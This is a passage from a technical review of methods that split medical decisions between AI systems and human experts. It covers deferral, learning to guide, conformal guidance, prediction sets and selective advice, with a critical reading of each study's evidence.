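Over months or years, experts may also get worse at work they no longer do. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible polyps during the examination. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

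The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It also provides little direct evidence about deferral, because the software gave suggestions during examinations that doctors still carried out themselves. The doctors may have become used to waiting for its marks. Under strict deferral, experts keep practising without such marks, which might preserve their skill on the kinds of case they receive.

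The experts would get no practice on the kinds of case the machine keeps. If the software broke down or the hospital changed the deferral rule, those cases would return to people who had not seen one for a long time. Alves and colleagues described a matching weakness in joint training, which can produce a classifier that is poor at the cases it usually defers. After a hospital had relied on both for years, neither the experts nor the classifier might be able to take over the other's cases easily.

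### Measuring the effect in a working system

A hospital that installs a deferral system will want to know whether deferring cases improves decisions. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) treats deferral like a medical treatment and estimates its effect on accuracy. If the hospital has the machine's answers to the deferred cases, it can compare them directly with the expert's.

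If only the expert's answers are available, the hospital can compare cases on either side of the threshold. Suppose the system defers every scan when its confidence is below 80%. Scans at 79% and 81% should be almost equally hard, so a jump in accuracy between them shows the effect of giving the decision to the expert. This method, called regression discontinuity, does not measure the effect for scans far from the threshold.

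Both comparisons measure the expert's accuracy under the current rule. They can show that the radiologist is more accurate than the machine on deferred scans, but not that the same radiologist would have done better with a different mix of scans or a shorter list. Causal methods of this kind usually assume that treating one case does not affect the outcome of another, but that may not hold here.

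To test whether deferral changes radiologists' accuracy, a hospital could randomly assign whole shifts to different deferral rules and include some of the same scans in every list. Differences in accuracy on those shared scans would show the effect of each rule. The galaxy experiment came close to this design, but it used laypeople and a session of about ten minutes.

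## Helping the expert without handing over a decision

Banerjee and colleagues propose learning to guide, in which the machine describes each case, for example by listing what is visible on a scan, and the expert makes every decision. This avoids leaving the expert alone with some cases, as deferral does, or showing the expert a ready-made answer, as suggestions do. The description, called guidance, must be understandable to the expert and informative about the decision.

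Existing models can describe a chest X-ray, but they are trained to imitate radiologists' reports, with no extra weight given to the details that matter most for a diagnosis. SLOG (Surrogate-based Learning to Guide) is a method for changing this training.

### How SLOG works

Developers start with a vision-language model, which writes text about images. They use it to generate guidance for a sample of scans, and an expert makes decisions with the help of that guidance. Each decision gets a quality rating between 0 and 1, based on either the known correct answer or another expert's assessment. If the expert judges both pneumonia and fracture, each scan gets two ratings.

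Ratings are expensive, so developers use the sample to train a second model that predicts them. This surrogate model takes the scan and a numerical representation of the guidance, and estimates how good the resulting decisions would be. (It stands in for the expert's ratings and is unrelated to the surrogate losses that train deferral rules.)

The developers then freeze the surrogate and continue training the vision-language model on the augmented loss

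L = R − λ × Q

where R is the usual cross-entropy loss for reproducing existing reports and Q is the average quality that the surrogate predicts for new guidance. The number λ sets how much predicted quality counts. With λ = 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning. With a very large λ, the model could learn to write text that the surrogate rates highly but that has little to do with the scan. The first term is there to prevent this.

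In their 2023 preprint, Banerjee and colleagues tested only the surrogate, on ratings they calculated from the labels in radiologists' reports. Its typical error was 0.1828, which they compared favourably with a "variance" of 0.1817 in the ratings. If 0.1817 is really a standard deviation, the surrogate did no better than always predicting the average rating.

### The evidence for SLOG

The longer paper tests the whole method, mostly on simulated experts. One experiment used computer-generated pictures of coloured objects and six yes-or-no rules, such as whether a picture contains a large red sphere or a green object. A program worked out the answers from the guidance text. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (sensitivity), was 97.1% with SLOG and 95.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

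Banerjee and colleagues tested SLOG on chest X-rays with three vision-language models. The task was to decide which of 14 labels applied to each X-ray, and a classifier called HumanProxy stood in for the doctor. F1 scores were low, and SLOG raised them only slightly compared with ordinary fine-tuning, from 32.6% to 33.9%, from 31.3% to 32.0% and from 31.0% to 32.9%. Even with the model that did best on pneumonia, SLOG's guidance led to the detection of only about 2% of pneumonia cases. The quality ratings also came from HumanProxy's answers, so SLOG may have learned what helps this classifier rather than what helps a doctor.

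One doctor took part, a pulmonologist with three years of clinical experience. The pulmonologist assessed guidance for 55 imaging studies, once from SLOG and once from the same model with ordinary fine-tuning, in random order and without knowing which was which. The results below pool all 14 labels:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | SLOG |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels found, out of 100 | 36 | 46 |
| False positives | 108 | 143 |
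| Recall | 36% | 46% |
| Precision | 25.0% | 24.3% |

SLOG's guidance led the pulmonologist to ten more correct labels and 35 more false ones, so it is an improvement only if missing a finding is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Banerjee and colleagues point out that over-detection is often considered less risky in medicine than missing a finding. But for lung lesions, false positives rose from 3 to 13, while true lesions found rose from none to one out of three. The results for single labels are also very uncertain. For example, the F1 score for fluid in the lungs (edema) was 34%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 57%.

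It is also unclear whether the pulmonologist saw the scans, since the description of the test mentions the generated reports but not the scans. If the pulmonologist saw only the reports, the test measured how much diagnostic information they contained, not how guidance affects a doctor who is looking at a patient's X-ray.

### ConfGuide's arguments for and against

Guidance that covers every possible finding can be long and hard to digest. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective method, ConfGuide, which needs no fine-tuning and works in three steps.

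An existing classifier gives each of the 14 labels a score, and the system flags every label whose score exceeds a threshold. A procedure called conformal risk control sets the threshold using scans with known labels. For each scan, it calculates the share of true labels that the flagged set misses. It then picks the strictest threshold for which

(sum of those shares + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of scans and α is the highest acceptable average miss rate. The added 1 acts as a safety margin, as if there were one more scan on which the system missed everything. If future scans resemble the ones used for calibration, their average miss rate should also stay below α.

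Next, Google's MedGemma model writes two or three sentences for and against each flagged finding. For an enlarged heart, it might write that the heart's outline looks wide, but that this kind of X-ray makes every heart look bigger. Its instructions are not to invent arguments for a side that the image doesn't support. The doctor then looks at the scan and the arguments and decides.

The researchers set α at 0.45, and on 500 test scans the flagged set missed an average of 43% of a scan's true labels, counting every scan equally. Pooled over all scans, it missed 35%, or about 487 of 1,392 labels. Nearly half of the missed labels were support devices, such as tubes, rather than diseases. The researchers could have chosen a stricter limit, but on the calibration scans, cutting the miss rate to 9% meant flagging an average of 11.6 of the 14 labels, compared with 7.3 at the chosen setting, which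 would hardly have narrowed the list.

ConfGuide marks findings outside the flagged set as absent, so the doctor cannot review them. This breaks the central rule of learning to guide, because the machine alone decides roughly half of the labels for each scan, just as it decides the cases it keeps under deferral.

Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, stood in for doctors. They judged the same flagged findings from the image with and without the arguments. Adding the arguments raised the F1 score from 47.1% to 50.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 42.3% to 48.9% for Qwen.

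The language models missed some findings much more often after reading the arguments. Edema was present in 78 scans. Without arguments, each model reported it in 63 of them, but with arguments, GPT-4o-mini reported it in only 31 and Qwen in 44. The flagged set also included eight of the nine collapsed lungs, and both models rejected all eight after reading the arguments. An argument against a finding can evidently persuade a reader to drop a correct answer, at least when the reader is a language model.

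Two clinicians also made 15 decisions each with ConfGuide. Banerjee and colleagues say it helped the clinicians identify some conditions but not others, and give no figures. They agree that a large study with people is needed.

Neither the SLOG nor the ConfGuide study compared doctors who had guidance with doctors who had a plain suggestion or no help. Guidance was proposed mainly to cause less anchoring than a suggestion does, but without these comparisons the results cannot show whether it succeeds.

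### Whether guidance prevents automation bias

Having a human make every decision does not prevent automation bias, which is a fault in how a person decides and so can only occur when a person is deciding. The radiologists in the mammography experiments made every decision, and wrong suggestions still misled them. This contradicts Banerjee and colleagues' argument that learning to guide prevents automation bias because the human makes all the decisions "by construction". The construction does ensure that somebody is formally responsible for each decision.

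The same paper recommends filtering out low-confidence guidance from the model "to prevent over-reliance", which implies that guidance can cause over-reliance.

Guidance can also imply a diagnosis without naming it. Suppose a patient has a fever, and the guidance reads: "Dense shadow in the lower right lung with air-filled airways running through it. No fluid around the lung. Normal heart size." Almost any radiologist would take this to mean pneumonia. If the shadow is a tumour, a radiologist who reports pneumonia without studying the image makes the same mistake as one who accepts the label "pneumonia" from a classifier.

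The model of anchoring by Rastogi and colleagues gives the same result for a label and a description with the same error rates. Suppose the machine writes a particular description for 70% of patients with pneumonia and 7% of other patients. A radiologist who reads it should multiply the odds of pneumonia by 10, so one whose own reading suggests a 20% chance should move to 71%. A radiologist who gives the machine's output double weight (β = 2) would instead multiply the odds by 100 and end up at 96%.

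Guidance becomes more like a suggestion as it better meets the requirement to be informative, and SLOG's training pushes it that way. The augmented loss rewards text that leads to correct decisions and has no penalty for giving the answer away. In the experiment with coloured objects, the guidance was so informative that a simple program could extract all six answers from it.

The guidance may also omit something important, because SLOG encourages the model to focus on the most relevant details, possibly at the expense of others. If the guidance leaves out a small nodule behind the heart, the radiologist may not look there. The NHS readers similarly found fewer of the cancers that their software had not marked.

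Guidance could still be safer than a suggestion, because it gives the expert something specific to check. A radiologist can look for a shadow in the lower right lung within seconds, whereas "pneumonia, 80%" gives no location to check. But this depends on how people behave, and earlier experiments with explanations give little reason for confidence. Clinicians using a biased model did no better when its explanations plainly showed that it was using irrelevant features.

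To test the claim, researchers could randomly assign doctors to read the same scans unaided, with a label, or with a description. The label and the description would come from the same model and be wrong on the same scans. If descriptions reduce over-reliance, doctors given descriptions should do better on those scans than doctors given labels, and this gain should be larger than any loss on the other scans.

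### The cost of working on every case

Learning to guide gives up the main practical benefit of deferral, which is that experts see fewer cases. Strong and colleagues object that decision-makers still spend the time and suffer the fatigue that deferral was meant to spare them.

In the example of 1,000 scans, a deferral system sends the radiologist 250. At three minutes per scan, reading those takes 12.5 hours, while reading all 1,000 takes 50. To match deferral, guidance would have to cut the time per scan to 45 seconds, including the time spent reading the guidance.

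Guidance also has to improve the radiologist's accuracy considerably to match the deferral system. The radiologist alone gets 883 scans right and the system gets 913, so guidance would have to prevent 30 of the radiologist's 117 errors, about a quarter, without causing new ones. The radiologist's whole shortfall is on the routine scans, where the machine is more accurate.

These drawbacks matter less where deferral is not an option. Banerjee and colleagues intend their method for high-stakes work where people must always be in control. In UK radiology, for example, a human must sign every report. The radiologist will therefore read all 1,000 scans in any case, and the useful comparison is between guidance, a suggestion and no help. If the law allows deferral, a hospital could provide guidance only on the 250 deferred scans and keep most of the time that deferral saves.

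### Other designs

Several other designs give the expert some help, or make better use of the expert's answer. They differ in what the expert sees and who has the final say:

| Design | What the expert sees | Who makes the final decision | Who took part in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided deferral | Reasons, a conclusion and a probability, on deferred cases | Machine on retained cases, expert on deferred ones | 20 biomedical researchers |
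| Expert-conditional advice | Extra information chosen for that expert | The chosen expert | Models only |
| Corrected answers | Nothing from the machine | Machine | Models and simulated sensors |
| Prediction sets | A shortlist of possible answers | Expert, but only from the shortlist | 2,751 people classifying images |
| Selective advice | The machine's answer, if it casts doubt on the expert's | Expert | Nobody, for the system described below |

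### Guided deferral

Strong and colleagues combine deferral with guidance. Their language model reads reports on spinal scans and sends its reasoning and a probability with each case it defers. In their example, the report describes a narrowed opening compressing a nerve, which supports the diagnosis, but never names the condition at that level, which counts against it. The model concludes that the condition is possible, with a probability of 60%.

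The system can take its confidence from this written probability, from a small classifier that reads the language model's internal state, or from the average of the two. It calculates

confidence = 2 × |p − 0.5|

and defers the case if the result is below a threshold. A probability of 60% gives a confidence of 0.2, so the system would probably defer that case. If the internal classifier says 90%, the average is 75% and the confidence 0.5, and the system might retain the case. When it uses the average, the expert may therefore see a probability that differs from the one behind the deferral.

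To make the system cheap enough for hospitals to run themselves, Strong and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on answers written by a 70-billion-parameter model. They discarded training answers that disagreed with the known diagnosis, but this filter can still leave in answers that support the right conclusion with poor reasoning.

The guidance is close to a suggestion because it includes a conclusion and a probability, but it spares the expert some work. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that clinicians given an unexplained output may have to reconstruct the reasoning behind it, which adds to their workload. Participants in the pilot became more accurate after reading the guidance, but none specialised in spinal disorders.

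### Choosing information for each expert

Help doesn't have to include the machine's opinion. A doctor might benefit more from a previous scan or a laboratory result, and which of these is more useful may depend on the doctor. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose both the expert and the information that the expert receives. The system makes this choice before it sees the information, and aims to minimise

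chance of error + expert's fee + information fee

Suppose doctor A is wrong on 20% of cases like this one and doctor B on 25%. Providing an earlier scan would reduce A's error rate to 19% and B's to 12%, and would cost as much as 0.02 errors. If the doctors charge the same fee, A's lowest total cost is 0.20, without the scan, and B's is 0.14, with it. The case should therefore go to B with the scan, although ordinary deferral would have sent it to A.

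Estimating how much each source helps each expert takes a lot of data. The researchers reduce the amount needed by using one expert's unaided answers as a reference, then estimating how often every other combination of expert and source fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If a combination fails 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when it is wrong, and the reference is wrong in 20% of cases, the combination's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

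Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking, where the extra information was retrieved text passages, and on fraud detection, where it was details such as the payment or device used. The method had the lowest average loss at every penalty they tried for using this information, but the margins were small. At one such penalty for each task, its loss was 0.576 on fact-checking, compared with 0.584 for a more standard method, and 0.253 on fraud detection, compared with 0.258.

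Every expert in these tests was a model, which can judge the same case repeatedly, with and without each piece of information, as if it had never seen the case before. Doctors remember their earlier answers, so the same data would be much harder to collect from them. The method also assumes that each expert responds to the information in a fixed way, but people may come to trust a source more or less with experience.

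### Correcting the expert's answer

A system can adjust the expert's answer afterwards instead of helping the expert beforehand. This makes sense if the expert's errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts temperatures that are too high by the same amount. Its raw forecasts might not be worth buying, but subtracting this error makes them useful.

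Their method works on numerical predictions. Let h be the machine's own prediction and M the expert's answer. The final prediction is

M + Δ(M − h)

where Δ is a correction that depends on how far the two disagree. The system learns Δ from past cases and fixes it before asking the expert. If the expert says 23 degrees and the correction at that level of disagreement is −2, the system outputs 21.

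Early corrections are poor, which can make a useful expert look bad. If the system then stops asking that expert, it never gathers the data to improve the correction. The method therefore favours experts whose corrected accuracy is still uncertain. Under the assumptions of the analysis, its regret after T cases grows roughly as the square root of T.

Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on temperatures from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi. The experts were simulated sensors and forecasting models. The method's total cost was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that use answers unchanged.

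Experts never see the machine's output, so they can't anchor on it, but they get no help from it either, and the machine makes the final decision. The method also assumes that asking experts for an answer doesn't change the answer they give. That is reasonable when the expert is a weather model, but a radiologist who learns that the system always lowers her risk estimates may start to raise them.

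### Limiting the expert's options

A prediction set is a shortlist of labels. Suppose a classifier gives pneumonia a score of 0.55, heart failure 0.30, chronic lung disease 0.10 and other causes 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.2, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure, and the doctor has to choose between them. Developers choose the cut-off using cases with known answers, so that the set contains the right label in, say, 95% of cases.

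If the right label is not in the set, the expert will be wrong. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time alone, and the set contains the right label 95% of the time. The expert then benefits from the set only if they choose correctly in more than 84% of the cases where it contains the right label (0.80/0.95). Shorter sets make the choice easier but exclude the right label more often.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) look for the best length by trying different cut-offs on real people. To speed up the search, they assume that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from a smaller set that still contained it, and that someone who fails would also have failed with a larger set. Each answer therefore provides information about several cut-offs.

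They tested their system on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 predictions about images. People who had to choose a label from the system's set were more accurate than those who could choose one outside it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) justifies the restriction on the grounds that, with a free choice, good results would depend on people knowing when to choose a label outside the set.

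This is the largest experiment with people on any of these designs, but the task was classifying images, not making medical decisions. Doctors may have better reasons to choose an answer outside the set, such as a symptom that the machine has no data on. The strict version also prevents them from choosing the right answer when the machine has excluded it. That fits badly with the European requirement that people be able to disregard an output.

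With only two possible labels, prediction sets amount to deferral. If the set contains only "normal", the machine has decided the case, and if it contains both "normal" and "pneumonia", the expert decides without help. Prediction sets can therefore add something to deferral only when there are at least three possible labels.

### Advice only when it may help

In the break-even calculation for the subtle scans, showing the machine's answer helped only if the radiologist followed it much more often when unsure than when sure. Selective advice is meant to do some of this selection for the expert by showing the machine's answer only when the expert seems likely to be wrong.

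Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024), in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, describe a system of this kind called BRIDGET. The expert records a provisional judgement while the machine makes its own prediction out of sight. If the two differ, the system calculates

(machine's probability for its label × machine's record on that label) − (machine's probability for the expert's label × expert's record on that label)

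and shows the machine's answer only if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose the machine gives pneumonia a probability of 0.8 and has a record of 0.9 on it, while the expert says "normal" and has a record of 0.95. The result is 0.72 − 0.19 = 0.53. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would ask whether the expert wants to change the answer. The expert can request an explanation first and is free to refuse.

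The records are flawed because the system treats the expert's final decision as the correct answer. An expert who wrongly rejects every suggestion keeps a perfect record, while the machine's record would gradually fall until the system stopped giving the advice that expert needs most. In the example, if the machine's record fell to 0.4, the result would be at most 0.13, and the system would make no suggestion.

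In BRIDGET, the expert can let the machine decide most cases once its predictions match the expert's decisions often enough. The machine then defers cases where its confidence is low, and can show the expert similar low-confidence cases, so that the expert can see why the case is difficult without being given an answer. To guard against over-reliance, the system also sends the expert some randomly chosen high-confidence cases. Mazzoni and colleagues propose BRIDGET but report no experiments.

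Specialists have used a simpler form of selective advice in routine work. In the German breast screening study, alerts appeared only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal that the software had classed as suspicious. Radiologists rejected most of the alerts, which suggests they did not accept them automatically. The alerts they did accept led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The alerts evidently helped to find cancers, although the study had no group that used the same software with the alerts switched off.
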